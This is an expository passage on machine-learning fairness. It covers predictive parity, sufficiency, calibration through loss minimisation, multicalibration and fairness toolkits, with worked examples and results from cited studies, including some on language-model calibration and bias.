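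Celis and colleagues tested the algorithm on false discovery rates, using five random splits of each dataset. Predictive parity holds exactly when these rates are equal across groups, but when they are unequal, their ratio can differ from the ratio of positive predictive values. In the hiring example, the false discovery rates of 0.20 and 0.40 have a ratio of 0.5, while the positive predictive values of 0.80 and 0.60 have a ratio of 0.75.

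On the Adult data, the constraint raised the ratio only from 0.84 to 0.85 and left accuracy at 0.83, so there was little unfairness to remove. Imposing statistical parity as well reduced accuracy to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. On German credit data for about 1,000 people, the algorithm reached a ratio of about 0.99, compared with about 0.85 for the best alternative. On COMPAS it reached only about 0.80, probably because it modelled the data as a normal distribution, which fitted COMPAS poorly. The method of Hardt and colleagues, which targets error rates, reached 0.98 on the same data.

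### When the best rule rejects the most qualified

The most accurate rule for a fixed target is easy to derive. For one group, take the error rate and subtract a multiplier m times the constraint's left-hand side. Apart from a constant, each person contributes f × [1 − 2η − m(η − t)]. The total is smallest when the classifier selects exactly the people whose bracket is negative, that is, when

(2 + m)·η > 1 + m·t.

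If m is above −2, dividing by 2 + m gives an ordinary cut-off of (1 + mt)/(2 + m). This is 1/2 when m is zero and approaches t as m grows. If m is below −2, 2 + m is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and the rule selects people below the cut-off instead of above it.

A floor on the positive predictive value never makes m negative, so it cannot cause this reversal. A ceiling can.

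Suppose 80% of a group is qualified and the target is 0.70. Selecting everyone gives a value of 0.80, and rejecting the people least likely to be qualified raises it, so no rule that selects everyone above a cut-off can reach 0.70. The employer has to reject some of the people most likely to be qualified. If the group has 1,000 members with η spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, the most accurate way to reach the target is to select the 500 people with η below 0.8. The multiplier is then −6, and the condition −4η > −3.2 is the same as η < 0.8.

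Statistical parity and equal opportunity do not create this problem, because selecting from the top can produce any selection rate or true positive rate between 0 and 1.

An employer who cares only about accuracy and parity might still choose such a low target because of the other group. Let group 1 be the group described above, and let group 0 have 9,000 members with η spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. Without a parity constraint, the employer selects everyone above 0.5 in group 0 and everyone in group 1. The positive predictive value is then 0.70 in group 0 and 0.80 in group 1, with 2,650 expected mistakes in total. The table shows how many mistakes parity adds at different targets.

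| Target | Selected in group 0 | Selected in group 1 | Extra mistakes, group 0 | Extra mistakes, group 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | η above 0.80 | η above 0.70 | 900 | 75 | 975 |
| 0.80 | η above 0.70 | Everyone | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.75 | η above 0.60 | η below 0.90 | 100 | 225 | 325 |
| 0.70 | η above 0.50 | η below 0.80 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The best target is 0.75. The employer then rejects the 250 most qualified people in group 1 and hires the other 750, because raising the standard for the much larger group 0 would add more mistakes. If the groups were equally large, the best target would be 0.80, and the employer would hire everyone in group 1 and make only 44 extra mistakes. Rejecting the most qualified people in group 1 becomes optimal once group 0 is more than about 5.6 times as large.

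A minimum of 0.70 in both groups would add no mistakes, since the unconstrained rule already meets it. The harm in this example comes entirely from requiring the two values to be equal.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove the general result for decision-makers who may value the two kinds of mistake differently. Fixing the positive predictive value fixes the average value of a selection, so the total value depends only on how many people the decision-maker selects. If that average is positive, the best rule selects as many people as it can while meeting the target positive predictive value. These are the people with the highest predicted probabilities if the target is above the group's base rate, and those with the lowest if it is below.

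They illustrate this with a bank that gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. Without a constraint, it lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.3. The pairs in the table are for groups 0 and 1.

| Population | Base rates | Unconstrained predictive values | Who gets a loan under predictive parity | Common predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar groups | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.63 | Above 0.27, above 0.33 | 0.64 |
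| Different groups of equal size | 0.39, 0.60 | 0.51, 0.63 | Above 0.44, above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| The same, with group 1 much smaller | 0.39, 0.60 | 0.51, 0.63 | Above 0.37, below 0.84 | 0.56 |

In the second population, people in the group with the lower base rate need at least a 0.44 chance of repaying to get a loan, while almost everyone in the other group gets one. In the third, the bank turns away the people in group 1 who are most likely to repay and lends to those most likely to default. Baumann (2025), whose dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* includes this work, questions whether constraints that leave some subgroups much worse off are appropriate.

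### When a cut-off for each group is enough

The three researchers behind the cut-off formula for linear constraints have also studied when ordinary cut-offs are optimal under predictive parity. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give selecting an unqualified person a cost of c and rejecting a qualified person a cost of 1 − c, so the unconstrained cut-off is c. Their condition compares two numbers:

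- the lowest positive predictive value of any group under the unconstrained rule
- the highest base rate of any group

If the lowest predictive value is at least as high as the highest base rate, every optimal classifier with predictive parity selects from the top in each group. In the worked case with two groups of 1,000, these values are 0.65 and 0.60, so the condition holds. In the example with groups of 9,000 and 1,000, they are 0.70 and 0.80, so it fails.

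The condition always holds when no group's base rate is above c, because people above a cut-off of c have an average probability of at least c of being qualified. So it is more likely to hold when false positives are weighted heavily or qualified people are rare. Cut-offs can also be optimal when the condition fails. For example, if the groups of 9,000 and 1,000 become equally large, the condition still fails, but the best rule selects everyone in group 1, which is a cut-off at the bottom of the range.

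Zeng and colleagues take any classifier that has predictive parity but does not use cut-offs, and construct a cut-off rule with parity and a lower loss. They use this construction because the Neyman-Pearson argument for linear constraints does not work for predictive parity.

They also prove that in some cases no optimal classifier with predictive parity uses ordinary cut-offs. Suppose the first group's unconstrained predictive value is below the second group's base rate. Let t₁ be the cut-off at which the first group's predictive value would start to exceed that base rate. For a positive number δ₁, let δ₂ be the share of the first group with η between c + δ₁ and t₁. The result holds if the first group makes up more than 2/(2 + δ₁δ₂) of the population.

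This bound is conservative, because cut-offs can fail in much less extreme populations than the theorem covers. In the example with 9,000 and 1,000 people, c is 0.5 and t₁ is 0.7. Setting δ₁ = 0.1, which gives the best bound, makes δ₂ about 0.11. The theorem then applies only if the larger group is more than 180 times the size of the smaller one, whereas the direct calculation gave a ratio of about 5.6.

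Their method for learning from data, FairBayes-DPP, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate η in each group.
2. Check the condition on the data. If it fails, stop and consider another fairness metric.
3. Try a range of cut-offs for one group. For each, find the cut-offs for the other groups that give the same positive predictive value. The value never falls as a cut-off rises, so repeatedly halving an interval finds them quickly.
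4. Keep the set of cut-offs with the lowest cost.

The method trains only one model and can handle any number of groups. It avoids the lack of convexity by searching over cut-offs instead of model parameters.

Zeng and colleagues first tested it on synthetic data for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. Group 1 made up 30% of the population, and the base rate in group 0 was 0.20. They trained on 50,000 examples, tested on 5,000 and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the results as the base rate in group 1 rises.

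| Base rate, group 1 | True gap without constraint | Best possible accuracy, without and with parity | Measured gap, ordinary model | Measured gap, FairBayes-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.814 and 0.814 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.781 and 0.781 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.113 | 0.781 and 0.778 | 0.113 | 0.038 |

In the last row, removing a gap of 0.113 lowers the best possible accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. FairBayes-DPP did not bring the measured gap to zero, but random variation in the test data probably accounts for much of the remainder, since the ordinary model in the first row has a measured gap of 0.046 even though the true gap is zero.

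On the Adult and COMPAS data, FairBayes-DPP had almost the same accuracy as an ordinary neural network and a smaller gap in predictive parity. Statistical tests over 100 runs gave p-values of about 0.0004 for Adult and 0.00000003 for COMPAS. These p-values overstate the certainty, because the runs reused the same data and so were not independent, and they do not measure how much smaller the gap was.

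For CelebA, a large neural network predicted 27 attributes of the people in the photographs, and the method compared men with women. One attribute, "young", violated the condition. Here are the results for four others:

| Attribute | Accuracy, ordinary and fair | Gap, ordinary and fair |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 0.959 and 0.959 | 0.069 and 0.007 |
| Arched eyebrows | 0.838 and 0.838 | 0.099 and 0.027 |
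| Attractive | 0.826 and 0.825 | 0.169 and 0.075 |
| Big lips | 0.717 and 0.706 | 0.115 and 0.023 |

### Equal false omission rates and sufficiency

Baumann and colleagues show that the best rule for equalising false omission rates (the share of rejected people who are qualified) mirrors the one for predictive parity. It rejects the people in a group who are least likely to be qualified if the target rate is below the group's base rate, and those most likely to be qualified if it is above.

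They applied both constraints to COMPAS data, using a logistic regression to estimate each defendant's chance of reoffending. Here "selected" means detained. The base rates were 0.40 for white defendants and 0.49 for others. They compared a court that treats both mistakes as equally bad with courts that give one mistake ten times the weight of the other. Each pair of numbers in the table lists white defendants first, then others.

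| Worse mistake | Cut-off without constraint | Predictive values without constraint | Cut-offs for equal predictive values | Cut-offs for equal false omission rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.47 |
| Detaining someone who would not reoffend | 0.85 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| Releasing someone who reoffends | 0.15 | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.15 |

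Without a constraint, the same model has no gap in predictive values in the second row and a gap of 0.08 in the third. In the third row, enforcing parity means detaining nearly all non-white defendants and far fewer white ones.

For yes/no decisions, sufficiency combines these two constraints. Together, the positive predictive value and the false omission rate determine how many people the classifier has to select, because a group's base rate is their average, weighted by the shares selected and rejected. Rearranging gives

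selection rate = (base rate − false omission rate) / (positive predictive value − false omission rate).

For a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false omission rate of 0.1, a group with a base rate of 0.5 needs a selection rate of 57%, and a group with a base rate of 0.2 needs 14%. A single cut-off per group usually cannot produce both the required predictive value and the required omission rate. Baumann and colleagues prove that the optimal rule must therefore treat people inconsistently in every group but one. For example, it might select people above a cut-off only with some probability, and so reject some people who are more likely to be qualified than others it selects.

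As they note, ordinary cut-offs can satisfy both requirements in exceptional cases. In the worked case, the cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.60 give a positive predictive value of 0.70 and a false omission rate of 0.30 in both groups. This works because η has the same spread in both groups, shifted by 0.2. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each group contains people with every probability from 0 to 1.

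### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Jiang and Dobriban also fix the target, but they search over error rates instead of classifiers. For a given dataset, a group's true and false positive rates determine all the metrics in this section, so the linear problem needs only two unknowns per group. The possible pairs of rates are those of an existing model's cut-offs and their random mixtures. The method has three steps:

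1. For each target on a grid, find the most accurate rates that keep every group's positive predictive value within half the permitted gap of the target. Any limits on statistical parity or error rates are linear and become part of the same problem.
2. Keep the best result over all targets. Jiang and Dobriban prove that the best target gives the optimal rates for the original problem.
3. Produce these rates by making some of the model's decisions at random, changing as few decisions as possible.

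Mixtures of cut-offs from the top never have a predictive value below the group's base rate, so this method cannot reject the most qualified people and select the rest. In the example with 9,000 and 1,000 people, it would use the target of 0.80 and make 400 extra mistakes instead of 325. Jiang and Dobriban cite Celis and colleagues for the claim that some rule with ordinary cut-offs is always optimal, but the theorem of Zeng and colleagues contradicts this claim. Celis and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the cut-off applies to a score that includes the multipliers and can fall as η rises.

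The table shows average results on COMPAS over 50 random splits, with a limit of 0.05 on four gaps at once. "Interval search" is the algorithm by Celis and colleagues, and the last row is an ideal method that has access to the test data.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
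| Statistical parity only | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Interval search | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Search over error rates | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Ideal method | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The new method is far more accurate than the interval search and nearly as accurate as the ideal method, although its average gap in predictive values slightly exceeds the limit. Enforcing statistical parity alone roughly doubled that gap, from 0.07 to 0.15. On US census data with five groups, the new method reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.07, but accuracy also fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

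Also requiring equal false omission rates was much harder. With limits of 0.05, often no classifier met all the constraints, so Jiang and Dobriban raised the limit to 0.10 and dropped the constraints on selection rates and false positive rates. On the census data, accuracy then fell from 0.78 to 0.57. The gap in selection rates rose from 0.24 to 0.48, and the gap in false positive rates from 0.09 to 0.57.

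*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) uses conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Its guarantee for predictive parity applies only if the permitted gap is no smaller than the largest total variation distance between any two groups' distributions, so it does not guarantee a small gap when those distributions differ greatly.

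All these methods assume that the classifier does not affect who is qualified. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people decide whether to comply with a requirement, based on how burdensome compliance is and how much they stand to gain. With suitable stakes, both groups comply at the same rate, and the resulting equal base rates make predictive parity compatible with equal error rates. If compliance is generally more burdensome for one group, equal compliance rates require different stakes for each group. Because the classifier can now change the number of qualified people, the denominator of equal opportunity is no longer fixed either.

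## Obtaining calibrated scores by minimising a loss

Predictive parity takes a search over targets, but ordinary training often comes close to calibration within groups with no fairness constraint at all, because of the losses that it usually minimises. If an applicant is qualified with probability η and gets a score of s, the expected losses are:

- squared loss: η(1 − s)² + (1 − η)s² = (s − η)² + η(1 − η), which is lowest at s = η
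- log loss: −η ln s − (1 − η) ln(1 − s), whose slope is (s − η)/(s(1 − s)), so it is also lowest at s = η

Both are therefore proper scoring rules. Nobody observes η, but the same reasoning applies to a set of people. Suppose only 60% of the people in group 1 with a score of 0.8 are qualified. Changing their score to 0.6 would lower their average squared loss by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. If the model's inputs identify the group, a model with this error has not minimised the loss.

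### A bound on the calibration error

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They compare a model with the ideal score P(Y=1 | X, A), which uses both the features and the group. The excess loss is the model's expected loss minus that of the ideal score. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the share of qualified people among members of their group with that score. The theorem is

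calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss / κ).

The same limit applies to the sufficiency gap, which compares the share of qualified people at each score in a group with the share at that score overall. Within a single group, the limit for both is 2 × √(excess loss / (κ × P(A=a))).

The constant κ measures how steeply the loss rises as the score moves away from the truth. It is 1 for squared loss and about 2.9 for log loss with logarithms to base 2. The theorem requires the loss to rise at least as fast as κ times the squared distance, and the expected loss to be lowest at the true probability. It makes no assumption about the training method, and the model does not need access to the group.

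The calibration gap has a tighter limit under squared loss, where the excess loss is the average squared difference between the model's scores and the ideal ones. Among members of a group with the same score, the share who are qualified is the average of their ideal scores, so the calibration gap cannot exceed the square root of the excess loss. For example, an excess loss of 0.0025 allows a gap of at most 0.05.

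Liu and colleagues also show that the square root is unavoidable. They construct problems in which n training examples reduce the excess loss to the order of 1/n, while the calibration gap stays on the order of 1/√n for any learning algorithm. An algorithm designed for calibration could therefore do better than ordinary training only by a constant factor in the worst case.

A low loss also forces the model to violate other criteria. Liu and colleagues measure separation by comparing the average score of qualified people in each group with that of all qualified people, doing the same for unqualified people, and averaging the differences. They prove that

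separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √(excess loss / κ).

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, and C is the share of the variance in Y that even the ideal score leaves unexplained. In the pool where η is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1, Q is 0.1 and C is about 0.75, so the ideal score has a separation gap of at least 0.075. Its actual gap is also 0.075. Qualified people have an average score of 0.69 in group 0 and 0.53 in group 1, and better training cannot remove this difference because the score is already the ideal one.

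Liu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression on the Adult data and on 7,214 defendants from Broward County. On the Adult data, the share of people with high incomes at each score was similar for men and women and across races. Removing group membership from the inputs made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. This overlap rules out large differences where the groups have many members, but it does not prove that the shares are equal.

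With more training data, both the log loss and the sufficiency gap fell. The separation gap did not, as the theorem predicts.

A score can be calibrated without being very useful. Giving everyone their group's base rate, 0.60 or 0.40 in the pool above, is perfectly calibrated but ignores all differences between applicants in the same group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that someone could deliberately discriminate by merging scores into coarse categories like these, and the scores would still be calibrated. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard only where one would expect unconstrained learning to be fair, given enough data.

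### Where ordinary training falls short

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts, and calibration can fail through any of them:

1. the gap between the trained model and the best model of the same type
2. the gap between that best model and the best possible use of the features
3. the gap between the best use of the features alone and the best use of the features and the group together

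Overfitting adds to the first part. A large neural network can give scores near 1 to every qualified person in the training data and near 0 to everyone else, which makes the training loss almost zero. Its scores for new applicants may be just as extreme, even if only 80% of those who get 0.99 are qualified. The theorem concerns the loss on the whole population, so a low training loss does not guarantee calibrated scores.

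The second part is large when the type of model is too simple. When Liu and colleagues removed features from the logistic regression, or constrained its weights more tightly, the log loss and the sufficiency gap rose together.

More data and a more flexible model do not reduce the third part. Suppose men and women with the same features reoffend with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A model without access to gender does best by predicting 0.3 for everyone, which is 0.1 too low for men and 0.1 too high for women. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports this pattern in criminal justice, where gender-blind tools tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending and underestimate men's. Adding group membership to the inputs can typically correct such errors, though it may be illegal or politically unacceptable.

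A small group's scores can be badly miscalibrated even when the total excess loss is low, because the loss is an average over everybody. If a group makes up 1% of the population and all its scores are wrong by 0.2, this adds only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 to the squared loss, so correcting those scores would barely reduce the loss that training minimises.

### Recalibrating each group

If the group is known when the model is used, the simplest repair is to correct each group's scores separately:

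1. Set aside labelled data that the model has not trained on.
2. Sort the people in each group into bins by score.
3. Replace each score with the share of people in its bin who are qualified.

In the following held-out data, the scores are right for group 0 but too high for part of group 1.

| Old score | Group 0, people (qualified) | Group 1, people (qualified) | New score, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
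| 0.8 | 100 (80) | 50 (30) | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 100 (60) | 100 (40) | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 100 (20) | 150 (30) | 0.2 |

Before the correction, half the people in group 1 have scores 0.2 too high, so the calibration gap is 0.10. Correcting these scores lowers the group's average squared loss from 0.22 to 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, the number of mistakes in group 1 falls from 110 to 90.

After the correction, the employer selects 50 of the 300 people in group 1 instead of 150, and still selects 200 from group 0. The correction improves calibration but moves the decisions much further from statistical parity and equal opportunity. The gap in selection rates grows from 0.17 to 0.50, and the gap in true positive rates grows from 0.18 to 0.58.

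The new scores are estimates. The 0.6, for example, comes from 50 people and has a standard error of about 0.07, so small groups need wide bins or a method with fewer parameters. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, and isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls.

Temperature scaling estimates a single number, T, and divides the log-odds of each score by it. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate T for each group. Scores never cross 0.5, so yes/no predictions at that cut-off and their accuracy stay the same. This also means the method could not make the correction in the table, which moves 100 people from 0.6 to 0.4.

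### Multicalibration

People belong to many groups at once, and calibration in each of them separately can hide errors where they overlap. Suppose 400 people all have a score of 0.5:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30 of 100 qualified | 70 of 100 qualified |
| 40 and over | 70 of 100 qualified | 30 of 100 qualified |

The score is exactly right for men, women, younger people and older people, but wrong by 0.2 in every cell of the table. Correcting each combination separately soon becomes impractical, because ten yes/no attributes divide a population into 1,024 cells, most of them probably too small to give reliable estimates.

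*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every group of a large, possibly overlapping collection. The groups must not be too small. The basic algorithm starts with any model and repeats two steps:

1. Find a group and a score for which the share of qualified people differs from the score by more than a chosen tolerance.
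2. Change the score of those people to the actual share.

The process stops when no such case remains. A correction for one group can disturb another, but the process must end because each correction lowers the average squared loss by the share of people affected times the square of the error. In the table, each of the four corrections affects a quarter of the people and lowers the loss by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. If every correction affects at least 1% of the population and fixes an error of at least 0.05, each lowers the loss by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections.

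This argument assumes that the shares are known exactly. In practice the algorithm estimates them from held-out data, and after many corrections it may be fitting noise. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of examples needed to guarantee good results on new data typically grows as 1/(α⁴λ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and λ is the width of the score bins. Halving both multiplies the number needed by about 45.

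*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the bins and the list of groups. It trains a series of small decision trees on the features and the model's current score, and uses their output to correct the score. Because a tree can split on both, it can find an error that affects, say, younger women with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The corrected score then becomes an input for the next round, and training stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The paper's experiments confirm that stopping early is necessary.

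### Does multicalibration improve on ordinary training?

Theory gives some reason to expect that a separate multicalibration step will often be unnecessary. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) shows that minimising the loss over large networks can produce multicalibration without one. But the result does not identify which groups a given network will cover, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. They also ask whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data it uses.

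Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine tabular, image and text datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not reduce the worst group's calibration error for simple neural networks. They did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large image and language models. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which ignore groups, sometimes did nearly as well.

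Tax and colleagues report more favourable results. On 11 tabular datasets, they measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows the average reduction in this measure compared with an uncorrected model, first over a very large set of automatically generated groups and then over fewer than 15 groups chosen in advance.

| Method | Generated groups | Chosen groups |
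|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Trees of depth two | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |

The original model was a logistic regression, a restricted class that leaves errors for a more flexible method to correct. This probably explains much of the difference from the neural networks of Hansen and colleagues. The algorithm also matters, since the original algorithm increased the error on four of the datasets with generated groups.

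At Meta, where Tax and colleagues work, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live use. It also improved log loss on 89% of 120 other models and overall calibration error on 86%. These figures show that the method is practical, but they do not measure calibration within groups.

Other recent studies also find that the benefit of correction depends on how well calibrated the original model is. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that correction generally reduced the error, except on one dataset where the original model was already well calibrated. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), models trained on incomplete or indirect labels were less calibrated than others and benefited especially from correction. General-purpose corrections can also increase the error. *Measuring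 multi-calibration* (2025) found, in a test on US census data about laptop computers, that isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error from about 0.05 to 0.03, but Platt scaling raised it to 0.4.

The evidence on language models is patchier, and the studies cited here do not include the strongest models of late 2026. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) asked models to estimate the chance that a person earns more than $50,000. Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave lower scores to Black people than to white or Asian people with the same actual rate of high incomes. Most other models showed no such striking difference. Calibration can also vary by language. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English, and Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language.

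*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models by having them assign urgency levels to emergency patients, then repeating the task with each patient's gender and name changed. The level changed in 10% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. When DeepSeek-V3.1's answer changed, the female version was 2.15 times as likely as the male one to get the less urgent level. Yet the model's gender calibration gap, measured against actual hospital admissions, was only 0.013. Calibration compares average outcomes among different patients with the same level, so it can miss a difference in how a model treats two versions of the same patient.

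The clearest recent evidence that multicalibration helps language models comes from groups of questions rather than groups of people. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) estimated how likely each answer from the model Qwen3-8B was to be correct. The table shows the average squared loss of these estimates on held-out answers to four sets of test questions.

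| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Binning, ignoring groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibration by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and type of reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary binning achieved most of the improvement, but multicalibration by topic lowered the remaining loss by 7% to 23%. Adding groups based on the model's written reasoning helped again, because errors within a topic had been cancelling out. Among computer security answers with estimates of 70% to 80%, the average estimate was 76% and 75% were correct. But the model was right on only 50% of those where it had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest.

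### Adding an error-rate constraint

A court or employer might want both calibrated scores and equal error rates. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied how far the two can be combined in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They extended error rates to scores. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of unqualified people, and the generalised false negative rate is the average amount by which qualified people's scores fall short of 1.

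Calibration ties the two rates together. Of n people with a calibrated score of s, n(1 − s) are unqualified, and their scores add up to ns(1 − s). The other ns are qualified, and their distances below 1 add up to the same number. So in a group with base rate p,

(1 − p) × false positive rate = p × false negative rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that imperfect scores cannot equalise both rates when base rates differ. Such scores can still equalise one of the rates, or one weighted sum of the two.

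Pleiss and colleagues equalise one rate by making the scores worse for the group with the lower rate. They replace the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because a random sample of the group contains the same share of qualified people as the whole group.

The earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 has base rates of 0.52 and 0.43. Each pair of rates in the table is for groups 0 and 1.

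| Share of group 0 given the base rate | False negative rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.23, 0.38 | 0.25, 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.27, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.29 |
| 61% | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.29 |

Equalising the false negative rates means replacing the model's scores for 61% of group 0 with the base rate of 0.52. This increases the gap in false positive rates from 0.04 to 0.13 and the group's average squared loss from 0.12 to 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of these people are selected, including those whose original score was 0.1.

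Pleiss and colleagues object that their own method makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and that it ignores information about randomly chosen people. A different method might share the burden more evenly within the group, but it could not reduce the total errors, because the base rate and the required error rate determine the other error rate through the equation that links the two error rates.

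Sometimes even withholding every individual score in a group does not equalise the error rates. In the pool with η from 0.2 to 1 and from 0 to 0.8, the false negative rates are 0.31 and 0.47. Giving everyone in group 0 the base rate of 0.60 raises the group's false negative rate only to 0.40. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to equalise false positive rates on COMPAS. On the Adult data they could equalise false negative rates for men and women, but the difference in false positive rates grew. The constraint added little error only on the heart disease data, where the groups' weighted errors were already almost equal.

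All this assumes that nobody can improve the scores of the group with the higher error rate. Pleiss and colleagues recommend trying to improve them by collecting more data or more informative features. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) also argues for gathering information instead of discarding it. Another option is to keep the scores calibrated and impose the error-rate constraint only when turning them into decisions, as with the group-wise cut-offs derived earlier. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) extends this approach to overlapping groups, and its accuracy guarantees require multicalibrated scores instead of the true probabilities.

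## Choosing a metric for a decision

An employer who wants to enforce a fairness metric with standard software will mostly find proper ones. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* lists the constraints that the library's algorithms support: statistical parity, equalized odds, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal error rates, and a limit on each group's average loss. Each metric's denominator depends only on the data. The list does not include predictive parity or calibration.

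This follows from how Fairlearn's code represents a constraint, as an average of some quantity over the members of a group who belong to an "event", such as Y = 1. Agarwal and colleagues' method does not allow the event to be "everyone the classifier selects". The library's MetricFrame tool can still calculate positive predictive value for each group, but the library cannot equalise those values.

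AIF360 follows the line less closely. It includes the same reduction, with the same parity constraints, but also a version of Celis and colleagues' interval search. This search can target the ratio of the groups' selection rates or, by default, the ratio of their false discovery rates.

| Metric | Proper? | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Yes | Can enforce | Can enforce |
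| Equal opportunity | Yes | Can enforce | Can enforce |
| Equalized odds | Yes, as two gaps | Can enforce | Can enforce |
| Predictive parity | No | Can only measure | Can enforce, through false discovery rates |

Users cannot always tell which fairness notion a method enforces. Defrance and colleagues checked the documentation of 13 AIF360 methods and found no fairness notion stated for three of them.

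Software support mainly reflects how easy a metric is to optimise. Fairlearn's developers say their algorithms can guarantee a small gap between groups, but warn that a small gap does not make the results fair. Bian and You (2025) have encountered computer scientists who think a fairness measure's mathematical correctness matters far more than societal considerations, and they reject this view in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*.

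### Who has an equal claim

One way to choose a metric is to decide which people have an equal claim to the benefit. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) call the feature that determines who has an equal claim the "claim differentiator". If all applicants have the same claim to a job, the employer should compare selection rates across groups. If only qualified applicants have a claim, it should compare true positive rates.

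On this view, the people with equal claims are those in the metric's denominator. For predictive parity, these would be the people the employer has selected, but being selected isn't what gives someone a claim to the job. Predictive parity makes more sense as a comparison of how well selections turn out. For example, if defaulting harms borrowers, predictive parity compares how often loans turn out well for the borrowers in each group.

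Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues also question whether groups with equal claims must always get equal benefits. Suppose one classifier selects 40% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, while another selects 20% of each. Only the second satisfies statistical parity, although both groups do worse under it. Philosophers call this problem with requiring equality the levelling-down objection. Alternatives include making the worse-off group as well off as possible and guaranteeing every group a minimum.

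A minimum positive predictive value for each group is a linear constraint in the optimisation, while predictive parity, which requires equal values across groups, is not. Someone who cares only that selections in every group are good enough can therefore set a minimum and avoid the main difficulty with predictive parity.

### Statistical parity and biased labels

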